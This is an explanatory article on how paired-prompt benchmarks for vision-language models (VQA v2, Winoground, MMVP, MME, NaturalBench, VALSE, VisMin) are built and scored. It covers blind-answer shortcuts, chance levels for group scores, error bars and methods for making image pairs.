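# Paired-prompt benchmarks for vision-language models: how minimal pairs are built, scored and interpreted

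## Why testing one question at a time can mislead

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. A benchmark for such a model is a fixed set of images and questions with known answers, usually scored by the share of questions the model gets right. A paired-prompt benchmark instead groups items that differ in one respect and have different right answers, such as the same question asked about two similar photographs, and gives credit only when the model gets the whole group right. Researchers turned to this format after finding that models could do well on ordinary benchmarks while making little use of the images.

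### Two kinds of model

Some vision-language models only score how well an image and a caption match. The best known is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced and which learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP has two networks: one turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a piece of text. As Bordes, Pang and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), training takes a batch of images and captions and adjusts both networks until each image's vector lies closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. SigLIP, the model of *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), drops this contest among captions and treats every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. *BiCLIP* (2026), a later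 paper that builds on such models, writes its score in a form that amounts to

score = *a* × (**i** · **t**) + *b*

where **i** and **t** are the image and text vectors, **i** · **t** grows as the two point in more nearly the same direction, *a* is a positive scale factor and *b* is an offset that the model learns. A matching model never produces a word. To find out how it classifies a picture, a tester offers it several captions and looks for the highest score.

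Other vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, answer questions about a picture in words. Developers commonly build these answering models by joining an image encoder to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. A tester can also get a match score from an answering model by asking "Does this figure show a red dog?" and using the probability it gives to "yes".

The standard task for answering models is visual question answering. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the task and introduced the first large dataset for it, which has 204,721 photographs, three worker-written questions about each, and ten people's answers to every question. A model gets one photograph and one question and replies with a word or a short phrase. The reply earns min(*n*/3, 1) credit, where *n* is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, so matching one person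 earns a third and matching three or more earns full credit. Averaging over all the questions gives a form of single-item accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, with each item counted on its own.

### Scoring well without looking

One of the first VQA dataset's own baselines scored 70.81% on the yes/no questions by answering "yes" to everything, so a model could score well on them without using the image. The score was higher than the share of people's answers to these questions that were "yes" (58.83%) because an answer got full credit if at least three of the ten people asked had given it.

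Agrawal and colleagues also trained a model that received only the question, without the image. It scored 50.39% overall, against 57.75% for the same design with the image. On questions beginning "Is there", the image did not improve accuracy, which was 86.50% without it and 86.37% with it. People scored 40.81% overall without the image and 83.30% with it, so they needed the image to answer well. The question-only model outscored people who could not see the image because it had learned patterns in this particular dataset.

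A blind solution is a way of scoring well without looking at the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) traced many of the blind solutions in VQA to how workers wrote the questions. The workers could see the photograph as they wrote, so they mostly asked whether there was a clock tower when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a..." scores 87%. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those starting "How many".

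Some questions can also be answered from general knowledge, without the image. *NaturalBench* (2024), which introduced a paired benchmark, lists examples from popular tests that came after VQA, such as whether there is a black giraffe in the image and whether the African elephant is the smallest or largest land animal. To measure the combined effect of lopsided answers and guessable questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the text of several benchmarks, training it on half of each benchmark's questions and answers and testing it on the other half. It scored far above chance, and on some benchmarks it matched LLaVA-1.5, a model that had trained on the images as well.

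Tests of models that match images to captions can mislead in similar ways. Bordes and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, which photographs nearly always show on top of a table. A model can prefer the caption "on the table" to "under the table", whatever the picture shows, and be right almost every time. They also warn that many benchmarks list the correct caption first and common software breaks ties in favour of the first option, so a model whose parameters are all zero could score 100%.

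Later models still have this problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on several benchmarks with and without the images. Every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark when the images were removed. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the gain from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. At least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions, though this pooled figure overstates what any one model could do.

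The same paper offers a reason why training does not correct this. The difference in training loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores the image equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the question almost determines the answer, the image adds little information, so ignoring it barely raises the loss.

A correct reply does not show how the model arrived at it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) searches models' internal activity for signs of blind answering. Because it could not observe blind answering directly in a reply to a question with an image, it labeled replies by a proxy, comparing each one with the same model's output when the image was missing.

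### A second image for every question

Goyal and colleagues tried to stop models from answering VQA questions without using the image. For each question, they looked for a second photograph, similar to the first, for which the same question had a different answer. Balancing the answers only across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because some wordings would still have predicted the answer. For example, the answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. When a yes/no question has one image for each answer, all the information about which answer is correct comes from the image.

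For each photograph, software found the 24 most similar ones in the collection, measuring similarity by the distance between vectors from an image-recognition network. A worker saw these 24 with the question and its original answer, and picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. ("What is the woman doing?" makes no sense without a woman in the picture.) Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the official one.

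Workers marked 22% of the questions "not possible", often because the object in question was small and missing from the similar photographs, or because the alternative, such as a banana that is not yellow, was rare. For about 9% of questions, the new majority answer was the same as the old one. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original.

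Models trained on the original VQA data did worse on the balanced data in VQA v2. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and a question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. Retraining on the balanced data raised the question-only model to 43.01%, which is high for a model that can't see the images. Its accuracy stayed high partly because some questions were never paired, and partly because VQA v2's headline accuracy still counted every item separately. A model that gave the same answer for both images in a pair could therefore get credit for the image where that answer was right.

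Goyal and colleagues also scored HieCoAtt, another model of the time, by pairs. After training on the old data, it had a single-item accuracy of 50.31% on the balanced data, but it answered both halves correctly in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both images in 59.9%. Training on balanced data raised the share of pairs answered correctly to 17.7% and lowered the share with identical answers to 49.4%. The single-item score alone does not show how often the model failed to tell the two photographs apart.

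### The minimal pair

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one relevant respect, where that difference changes the right answer. The term comes from linguistics, where "pat" and "bat" are a minimal pair because changing one sound turns one word into the other. Testing with minimal pairs is much like running a controlled experiment, in which the tester changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the response changes.

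The idea took hold in AI through a puzzle about pronouns. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) recounts Terry Winograd's original example, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes who "they" are. The Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012 turned this into a test of common sense with 273 expert-written examples. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. The writers chose words that could describe either object, so knowing which words tend to occur together should help little.

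Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, applied minimal pairs to grammar on a much larger scale, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and a language model gets credit if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Pairing helps because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, and two nearly identical sentences share most of that. Software generated the sentences from templates and sometimes produced odd ones, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) later criticised the templates for producing sentences with implausible meanings and little variety in structure. This limits how far the results apply to ordinary language,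 even if each comparison is fair.

A BLiMP pair requires one judgement, a choice between two sentences, while Winograd twins require a separate judgement for each sentence. For years, researchers scored those two judgements separately. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that this overstated what the models could do. They proposed giving each pair the lower of its two scores, so that a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. RoBERTa-large, a language model with extra training on similar puzzles, got 89.71% of individual Winograd sentences right and 79.41% of the pairs. On WinoGrande, a larger crowdsourced collection, the figures were 71.49% and 58.45%.

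Some drop is unavoidable under a stricter rule, because guessing between two options succeeds half the time on one sentence but only a quarter of the time on a pair. BERT-large, an older model that Elazar and colleagues tested without extra training, is a more revealing case. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and had the model choose between the two words that distinguish the twins, "large" and "small" in the trophy example. The model scored 61.41% on single sentences, which looks like modest ability. Its score on pairs was 23.91%, slightly worse than guessing, because it chose the same word for both twins in about three pairs out of four.

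Pairing does not remove every shortcut, because a model still earns the point if a hidden clue reveals the answers to both sentences in a pair. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the Winograd sentences, leaving fragments that nobody could sensibly resolve, RoBERTa-large still got 40.35% of the pairs right.

### A mug in some grass

Thrush and colleagues brought the twin format to images with Winoground, a set of 400 hand-made examples, and adopted Elazar and colleagues' argument for scoring each example as a whole. Every example has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, so the captions cannot be matched to the images without considering word order. Matching models at the time had difficulty with word order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested four of them and found that they had little preference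 for a correct caption over a scrambled version.

One of the Winoground pairs, which Diwan, Berry and colleagues quote in *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), sets "there is a mug in some grass" against "there is some grass in a mug". One image shows a mug surrounded by grass, the other a mug with grass inside it. Suppose a tester shows an answering model only the first image and asks, "Is there a mug in some grass?" The model replies "yes", which is correct. Several quite different habits would have led to that reply:

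| What the model does | Mug surrounded by grass (right answer: yes) | Grass inside a mug (right answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Works out which object is inside the other | yes | no |
| Says "yes" to every question | yes | yes |
| Detects a mug and some grass, ignores their arrangement | yes | yes |
| Ignores the image and judges that mugs do end up in grass | yes | yes |
| Guesses | yes, half the time | no, half the time |

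The first image alone isn't enough to distinguish a model that interprets the scene correctly from one that ignores the image. The same problem applies to a model that scores how well captions match an image. If it scores "a mug in some grass" above "some grass in a mug" for the first image, it may have detected the arrangement, or it may score that caption higher for any picture containing a mug and grass.

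A model that says "yes" again for the second image, where the correct answer is "no", has failed to distinguish the two scenes in its answers. It gets no credit for the pair, even though half its answers were right. A "no" is much better evidence that the image affected the model's answers than the first "yes" alone, although random guessing gets both answers right one time in four. A failed pair doesn't show why the model failed, because a model that says "yes" to everything and one that detects both objects but ignores their arrangement give the same answers to both images.

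## Choosing a pair format and a score

The mug example asks the same question about each of two images. A benchmark builder can also pair one image with two texts, or cross two images with two texts. These formats block different shortcuts, and their scores have chance levels from 50% to 6.25%. A score of 40% can therefore be below chance on one benchmark and well above it on another.

### One image with two texts

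An easy way to make a pair is to change one detail in an image's existing caption. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) does this for six linguistic phenomena, including counting, spatial relations and actions, and calls the altered caption a foil. For example, the foil for "A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table" replaces "on" with "underneath". A model that scores how well a caption matches an image passes if it scores the true caption higher than the foil.

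Both texts go with the same image, so a model gains nothing from a tendency to score some images higher than others. It can still pick the right caption without the image if the foil is the less natural sentence. Parcalabescu and colleagues tested for this with GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early text-only language models, by choosing whichever sentence was more predictable under the model. On many parts of the benchmark, accuracy was near the chance level of 50%. But GPT-1 reached 77.2% on spatial relations, and GPT-2 reached 76.9% on foils that swap who does what to whom. The best of the five vision-language models in the study reached only 67.7% and 68.6%. Some of the swaps were absurd, such as "A ball throws a tennis player", which a model can reject without seeing the image. Anyone who uses this format should run a text-only model on the finished pairs and treat its score, if it is above 50%,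 as the baseline that vision-language models must exceed.

The two texts can also be questions. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two yes-or-no questions for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so a model that always answers "yes" never gets both right. The benchmark has 14 subtasks, from counting objects to translating text.

This doesn't stop a model from guessing each answer from the wording. According to *NaturalBench*, the right answer to MME's question "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and it is always "no" when "furniture" replaces "painting". A model that has learned what artworks usually are can get both questions in such a pair right without the image.

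### One question with two images

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a benchmark with 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. A typical question is "Is the dog facing left or right?", which has a different answer for each image in the pair. The model gets each image separately, with no memory of the other, and earns credit only if it answers correctly for both.

As with the paired photographs in VQA v2, a model can't determine the answer from the text alone. Under paired scoring, always picking the first option scores zero, as does always answering "yes". Reversing the order of the options changed the score of GPT-4V, the best model tested, from 38.7% to 40.3%, a difference of two or three pairs.

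With this format, a model can use a shortcut in the images instead of processing the question closely. Suppose the mug surrounded by grass is outdoors and the mug with grass inside it is on a kitchen table. A model that answers "yes" for outdoor scenes and "no" for indoor ones would pass "Is there a mug in some grass?" without determining whether the mug is in the grass.

### Two images crossed with two texts

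The tester can close that gap by also asking "Is there some grass in a mug?", for which the right answers are "no" for the outdoor picture and "yes" for the indoor one. The model that says "yes" to outdoor scenes gets both of these wrong. Crossing the two images with the two texts gives a two-by-two group of four combinations to judge.

Thrush and colleagues used this format with captions in Winoground, which has 400 groups, or 1,600 combinations. NaturalBench uses it with questions and has 1,900 groups in English, or 7,600 combinations. In each NaturalBench group, changing only the image or only the question changes the answer. *NaturalBench* reports that text-only training raised GPT-3.5 far above chance on older benchmarks but left it at chance on this one.

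A two-by-two group can still be easy in ways the builder did not intend. If one question mentions a red shirt and the other a bicycle, a model can pass by recognising objects, without understanding how they relate. Winoground prevents this by using the same words in both captions, and builders can apply the same rule to any format with two texts.

The regular structure is also a clue if the model sees a whole group at once. In a yes-or-no group of this kind, one question has the answers "yes, no" and the other has "no, yes". A model that used this pattern could guess which question was which and get the whole group right half the time. The tester should therefore present every combination in a separate conversation.

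For most purposes the two-by-two group is the safest choice. It contains the smaller formats, so a tester can report their scores from the same answers. However, it requires four judgements per group, and the builder has to find two images for which both texts make sense. If that is impractical, one question with two images is the better of the smaller formats for a model that answers questions, because it rules out answers based on the text alone.

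### The standard scores

The scores in common use, with the chance levels for questions that have two possible answers, are:

| Score | What earns credit | Benchmark | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (single-item accuracy) | One right answer | MME, NaturalBench | 50% |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | For one image, the caption outscores the foil | VALSE | 50% |
| Accuracy+, or image accuracy | Right answers to both questions about one image | MME, NaturalBench | 25% |
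| Paired accuracy, or question accuracy | Right answers to one question on both images | MMVP, NaturalBench | 25% |
| Group accuracy | Four right answers in a two-by-two group | NaturalBench | 6.25% (1/16) |
| Text score | The right caption scores higher for each of two images | Winoground | 25% |
| Image score | The right image scores higher for each of two captions | Winoground | 25% |
| Group score | Text score and image score both pass | Winoground | 16.67% (1/6) |

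The names are easy to mix up. *Image accuracy* is similar to *text score*, since both keep the image fixed and change the text, while *question accuracy* is similar to *image score*, since both keep the text fixed and change the image. But in a two-by-two group, a model has two chances to earn image accuracy and only one to earn the text score, which requires the right caption for both images.

The same set of answers can produce very different scores, depending on the measure. On NaturalBench, OpenAI's o3 model got 86.1% of single answers right, but its question accuracy was 73.4%, its image accuracy 75.0% and its group accuracy 55.1%. *NaturalBench* reports that people scored 97.5%, 94.6%, 95.0% and 92.1% on the same four measures. The gap between o3 and people is 11 points on single answers and 37 points on group accuracy.

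Besides ranking accuracy, VALSE has four scores, each with a chance level of 50%. For these, the model judges separately whether the caption and the foil match the image. Three of the scores are the share of all judgements that are right, the share of captions the model accepts and the share of foils it rejects. Parcalabescu and colleagues call the last two "precision" and "foil precision", terms that usually mean something else. The fourth score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen caption outscores a randomly chosen foil.

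Ranking the caption above the foil is a more lenient test than judging each text separately. ViLBERT 12-in-1, the best model in the VALSE study, ranked the caption higher in 75.7% of the pairs in the main set on pronoun reference. When it judged each text separately, it was right only 54.4% of the time, because it also accepted most of the foils. Ranking suits a matching model, which has no natural score threshold for a "yes". Separate judgements are closer to how people use an answering model, since they ask it one question at a time.

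A benchmark also needs a rule for ties. Winoground's formulas require the right combination to score strictly higher, while VALSE's published formula counts a tie as correct. A model that gave every combination the same score would get 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Exact ties are rare with finely graded scores such as CLIP's, but common when a score can take only a few values.

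Ties counted as failures in Winoground's human baseline. Thrush and colleagues showed each image-caption combination to at least ten crowd workers and used the share who said that the caption matched as the human score. In one group, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images. In one image the kid has the magnifying glass, and in the other the kid looks at people through it. The two images tied at 100%, so the crowd failed the group.

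### Why chance is 1/16 for answers and 1/6 for match scores

A model that answers each of four yes-or-no questions by flipping a fair coin produces one of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely sets of answers. Only one set has all four answers right, so the chance level for group accuracy is 1/16.

For match scores, suppose that a model gives each combination a random number, independently and without ties. Call the scores of the two correct combinations A and B, and those of the two wrong ones x and y:

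| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | A | x |
| Image 2 | y | B |

The text score compares numbers within rows and requires A > x and B > y. The image score compares numbers within columns and requires A > y and B > x. Each score depends on two separate comparisons with even odds, so its chance level is 1/4.

The group score requires all four comparisons to come out right, which means that A and B must both be higher than x and y. Four numbers can fall in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all equally likely here. A and B take the top two places in four of them (from highest to lowest):

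- A, B, x, y
- A, B, y, x
- B, A, x, y
- B, A, y, x

The chance level is therefore 4/24, or 1/6.

The chance is 1/6 rather than 1/16 because the four comparisons reuse the same numbers. If A is higher than x and B is higher than y, then A and B are probably both high, so the other two comparisons are likely to be right too. A model passes the text score in six of the 24 orders: the four above, plus (A, x, B, y) and (B, y, A, x). Four of those six also pass the image score. A random model therefore passes the text score 1/4 of the time and, when it does, passes the image score 2/3 of the time, which gives 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

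*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) gives the chance level of the group score for a group of *k* images and *k* captions as (*k* − 1)!/(2*k* − 1)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This is 1/6 for *k* = 2 and 1/60 for *k* = 3.

For this reason, benchmarks with similar names can have different chance levels. Chance is 6.25% on NaturalBench but 16.67% on its version for matching models, which is scored like Winoground. Chance on MMVP is 25%, but it is 16.67% on MMVP-VLM when Zhu and colleagues use the group score.

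A model can score below chance. The version of CLIP that Thrush and colleagues tested had a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.50% and a group score of 8.00%, which is about half the group score's chance level of 1/6. That level assumes that match scores are independent random numbers, but real match scores are not. If one image gets higher match scores than the other with both captions, the model fails the image score and therefore the group score. A group score below 1/6 therefore suggests that the model prefers one image regardless of the caption. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, a small version of SigLIP had a group score of 10.25%, while GPT-4.1, an answering model, reached 69.75%. The human group score is 85.50%.

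### One group, scored every way

The following numbers are invented. They are the probabilities with which an answering model says "yes" when asked whether each caption fits each image:

| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Mug surrounded by grass | **0.55** | 0.40 |
| Grass inside a mug | 0.60 | **0.80** |

The correct combinations are in bold. Counting anything above 0.5 as a "yes" turns the same numbers into yes-or-no answers. The model's answers are then "yes" and "no" for the first image, and "yes" twice for the second.

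| Score | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 0.55 > 0.40 and 0.80 > 0.60 | 2 of 2 |
| Text score | Both of those comparisons are right | Pass |
| Image score | 0.80 > 0.40, but 0.55 < 0.60 | Fail |
| Group score | The image score fails | Fail |
| Accuracy | One wrong "yes" | 3 of 4 |
| Image accuracy, or accuracy+ | Right on both questions for the first image only | 1 of 2 |
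| Question accuracy | Right on both images for the second question only | 1 of 2 |
| Group accuracy | One of the four answers is wrong | Fail |

The model picks the right caption for each image, but it picks the second image for both captions. Depending on the score, this group adds full credit, three-quarters, half or nothing to the model's result. (An alternative that Zhu and colleagues propose, the group matching score, compares the sums 0.55 + 0.80 and 0.40 + 0.60 and would pass this group.)

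No cut-off would make this example pass on group accuracy, because the wrong combination at 0.60 scores above the correct one at 0.55. The group score passes exactly when some cut-off separates the correct combinations from the wrong ones. Group accuracy is stricter, because the model's own cut-off has to separate them. If the numbers in the left column were 0.75 and 0.60, the group score would pass, but the model would still say "yes" to the wrong combination at 0.60 and fail on group accuracy.

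### MME's summed score

Fu and colleagues score each subtask by adding accuracy and accuracy+, both in percent, for a maximum of 200. The maximum total is 2,000 for the ten perception subtasks and 800 for the four cognition subtasks.

A coin flip scores 50 for accuracy and 25 for accuracy+, or 75 out of 200. Always answering "yes" scores 50 for accuracy and 0 for accuracy+, or 50 out of 200. Neither strategy uses the image, but the coin flip scores 50% higher. Across all the perception subtasks, a coin flip would score 750 and a constant "yes" 500. When a model gives the same answer to both questions about an image, the sum of the two metrics still gives it a quarter of the credit it would get for answering both correctly.

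Some models scored exactly what a constant answer would. PandaGPT had an accuracy of 50.00% and an accuracy+ of 0.00% on the counting, position, colour and text-reading subtasks. If all its replies were "yes" or "no", it must have got exactly one of the two questions right for every image, which means that it gave the same reply to both. A reader could not infer this from the summed score of 50 alone, because other mixtures of right and wrong answers also add up to 50.

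The sum can also make a weak result look better. GPT-4V's 95 points on position consist of 65.00% accuracy and 30.00% accuracy+, and the second figure is close to the 25% expected from guessing. On recognising celebrities, GPT-4V scored zero on both measures, a lower total than it would get by giving the same answer every time, most likely because it declined to identify people. Benchmark builders should decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, and should report refusals separately.

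Some of these subtasks are small. The object-existence subtask has 30 images and 60 questions, so one more right answer can add 1.67 points to accuracy and 3.33 to accuracy+. Five models tied for first place on it with 195 points, one question ahead of GPT-4V, which had 190.

### Error bars

A benchmark is a sample of the pairs its builder could have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. An error bar shows how large that difference is likely to be. The calculation should treat each pair or group as one observation, because answers within a pair share an image or question and so are not independent.

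Treating paired answers as independent can make the error bar too large or too small. For PandaGPT's 60 answers about object counts, it would give an accuracy of 50%, plus or minus 13 points. But a model that gives the same reply to both questions about an image will get exactly 50% on any set of such pairs, so its accuracy has no sampling error. The error bar is too small when both answers in a pair tend to be wrong together, for example because the photograph is blurred.

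For a score that each pair or group either passes or fails, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share that pass and *n* is the number of pairs or groups. GPT-4.1's group score of 69.75% on Winoground means that it passed 279 of 400 groups. The square root is √(0.6975 × 0.3025/400) = 0.023, and 1.96 times this is 0.045. The interval therefore runs from about 65% to 74%. Using all 1,600 combinations as *n* would wrongly halve its width. For single-item accuracy, the tester can work out the share of right answers within each pair, take the standard deviation of those shares and divide it by √*n*.

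For a score near 50%, the sizes of the four benchmarks give these margins:

| Benchmark | Pairs or groups | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| MME, one of the small subtasks | 30 | ±17.9 points |
| MMVP | 150 | ±8.0 points |
| Winoground | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| NaturalBench (English) | 1,900 | ±2.2 points |

Several published comparisons look less certain once sampling error is considered. *Eyes Wide Shut?* describes every model except GPT-4V and Gemini as below the level of random guessing on MMVP. One of those models, LLaVA-1.5, scored 24.7% on the 150 pairs, with a confidence interval from about 18% to 32%. That interval includes the 25% expected by chance, so the score is indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-4V's accuracy+ of 30.00% on MME's position subtask has an interval from about 14% to 46%, which also includes chance.

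Thrush and colleagues calculated their Winoground intervals differently, by dividing the 400 groups into four sets of 100, scoring each set and using the spread of the four scores. With only four values, the correct multiplier (from Student's *t*-distribution) is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the intervals tend to be wider. Their width also depends heavily on how much the four scores happen to differ. The table compares some of these published intervals with ones calculated directly from all 400 groups. UNITER, ViLLA and VinVL are matching models of the time.

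| Result | Score | Published interval | Interval from 400 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, text score | 89.50% | 88.58–90.42% | 86.5–92.5% |
| CLIP, text score | 30.75% | 21.90–39.60% | 26.2–35.3% |
| UNITER (large), group score | 10.50% | 8.45–12.55% | 7.5–13.5% |
| ViLLA (large), group score | 11.00% | 5.97–16.03% | 7.9–14.1% |
| VinVL, group score | 14.50% | 10.71–18.29% | 11.0–18.0% |

UNITER and ViLLA have almost the same score, but ViLLA's published interval is more than twice as wide. The direct method gives them nearly equal intervals, as it should for similar scores on the same number of groups. The choice of method can change a conclusion. For CLIP's text score, the direct interval is entirely above the 25% chance level, but the published interval includes 25%. VinVL's group score is below the chance level of 16.67%, but both of its intervals include that level, so the result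 doesn't show that VinVL did worse than guessing. The direct method is the better default because it uses all 400 results instead of four averages. When only a handful of groups pass or fail, it becomes unreliable, and a Wilson interval, a standard correction for such cases, is safer.

Comparing two models on the same benchmark requires a different calculation, because a group that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The calculation uses the number of groups that only one of the models passes. Suppose that one model passes 260 of 400 groups (65%) and another passes 240 (60%), with 40 groups passed only by the first and 20 only by the second. The standard error of the difference is √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/400)/400, or 1.9 points, so the 5-point lead has a 95% interval from about 1 to 9 points. This interval excludes zero, even though the two models' separate intervals overlap. A benchmark's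 publisher has to release each model's result for every group to make this comparison possible, since the overall scores do not contain these counts.

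## Finding or making the pairs, and checking them

These scores all rely on the items in a pair differing in the way the builder intended. Builders get such pairs in four main ways: experts write them, software searches photo collections for images that an encoder confuses, software looks for captions that a model matches to the wrong photo, or an image editor turns one picture into another.

### Writing pairs by hand

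Thrush and colleagues had four annotators make Winoground's 400 groups by hand. All four had extensive experience in vision-language research and computational linguistics. They worked together, writing captions and looking for matching photos in the Getty Images library. The two captions in each group had to use the same words, and the annotator had to prefer the intended matches between captions and images to the swapped ones.

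The annotators also tagged what the reordering changed. The reordering moves words such as verbs, adjectives or prepositions in 233 groups, swaps objects in 141, and does both in 26, as when "it's a fire truck" becomes "it's a truck fire". Testers can use these tags to report a separate score for each type of change, though a score from 26 groups has a margin of error of up to about ±19 points.

Experts can follow a strict rule and think of contrasts that an automatic search would be unlikely to find. But the work is slow, and they have to use existing photos. Thrush and colleagues tagged only 31 groups as having both photos from the same series, which usually means the same people and similar backgrounds and lighting. In most of the other groups, the photos probably differ in more ways than the captions describe.

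### Searching for photos that an encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* found the pairs for MMVP by comparing photos from the ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics collections using two image encoders, CLIP ViT-L-14 and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. It kept a pair if the cosine similarity between the two photos' vectors was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) If two visibly different photos have nearly the same CLIP vector, the vectors must contain little of what distinguishes them.

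The researchers then identified the detail that CLIP had missed in each pair and wrote a question about it. This method needs no captions, and it finds details that captions often leave out, such as which way a dog is facing. However, it can only find differences that DINOv2 captures, so the benchmark excludes details that both encoders miss. It also doesn't control for other differences between the two photos.

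### Mining mismatched captions

NaturalBench's builders started from photos that already had captions and automated most of the writing. *NaturalBench* gives the following steps for Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs:

1. Two matching models, a version of CLIP and BLIP-2, score photos against captions. In the notation used above for the group score, two photos with their captions count as a mismatch for a model if A < x, A < y, B < x or B < y, so that at least one wrong combination outscores a right one. Software keeps the pairs that both models mismatch.
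2. One photo can form mismatches with many others, so software keeps one of them at random. This leaves about 2,000 pairs.
3. Annotators discard about 800 pairs in which one caption describes both photos, leaving 1,200.
4. ChatGPT receives the two captions, without the photos, and writes two questions. The answer to one should be "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and the other question should have the opposite answers. A variant of the prompt asks for multiple-choice questions with options A and B.
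5. For each combination of photo and question, two annotators choose between the two possible answers and "unanswerable". The combination stays only if both choose the right answer.
6. If they fail or disagree, ChatGPT writes new questions, up to three times.

The 1,200 pairs yielded 2,600 yes-or-no items and 1,000 multiple-choice items, which together made 900 groups of four. Another 1,000 groups came from DOCCI, a collection whose captions are more than 100 words long, so ChatGPT first had to shorten them for the matching models. The annotation took about 500 hours in total and, at $14 an hour, cost roughly $7,000.

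Step 5 is necessary because captions omit details, and a language model given only the captions can easily treat a detail missing from one caption as absent from that photo. For one pair, ChatGPT generated the question "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", but the answer was "yes" for both photos.

This is the easiest way to get a large set of two-by-two groups with real photographs, and a builder can repeat it with new photos when the old ones have leaked into training data. Its main weaknesses are that the photos can differ in many ways at once and that the builder selects pairs that particular models fail on.

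### Editing one image into another

In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) objected that the paired images in Winoground and MMVP differ in several respects, such as their objects and backgrounds, so they used image generators to change one thing at a time. To change an object or attribute, they had a language model read the caption of a photo from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and propose an edit, such as turning a dog into a doll. Other software located the dog, and an inpainting model, which fills in a chosen region of an image, painted a doll there.

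Counts and positions were harder because the image generators of the time were bad at controlling them. For these pairs, the language model produced a scene description with a box for each object, and a generator that accepts such layouts drew the scene. To make the partner image, software moved the objects to new boxes or removed some of them.

Most of the results were unusable. A language model wrote questions about each edited image, and LLaVA, an answering model, answered them. Images with wrong answers were out, which removed 75%. Five annotators then judged what remained in four steps, with at least four having to agree each time:

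| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The image looks natural, the caption makes sense and the two match | 26% |
| The image shows the requested edit and no other change | 80% |
| The edit instruction changes only one aspect | 84% |
| The new caption makes that edit and no other change | 95% |

If each rate applies to the images that passed the previous step, about one in six passed all four steps, or one in 24 if the automatic filter is included. The finished benchmark has 2,084 items. Most of the images that failed on naturalness were counting or position scenes.

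Existing sets of edited images may need rechecking. For MultiInpaintCOCO, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) reviewed the 1,260 examples in InpaintCOCO, an earlier English dataset in which each example has one inpainted object and one changed word in the caption. They removed about a quarter of the examples, leaving 953, because the images had visible editing artifacts or the edits were too subtle to justify a different caption. They also corrected inaccurate captions.

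They then extended the set to 13 more languages by machine translation, which native speakers corrected. When given a right caption in another language and a wrong one in English, most models tended to choose the English one, so both texts should be in the same language.

Image editors have improved a great deal since VisMin. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which pairs original images with altered ones, partly made with GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. For each item it records the right answer and the answer a model would give if it relied on what such things usually look like, so a tester can see whether a mistake is the predicted one. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports making 4,396 edited images from 5,079 attempts with Qwen-Image-3.0, in about 17 hours and for 643 yuan. Those images were for training, and the 86.6%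 success rate isn't comparable with VisMin's 26%, the share that human judges accepted. The low price does show that producing candidates now costs very little, so most of the expense of a benchmark is in checking them.

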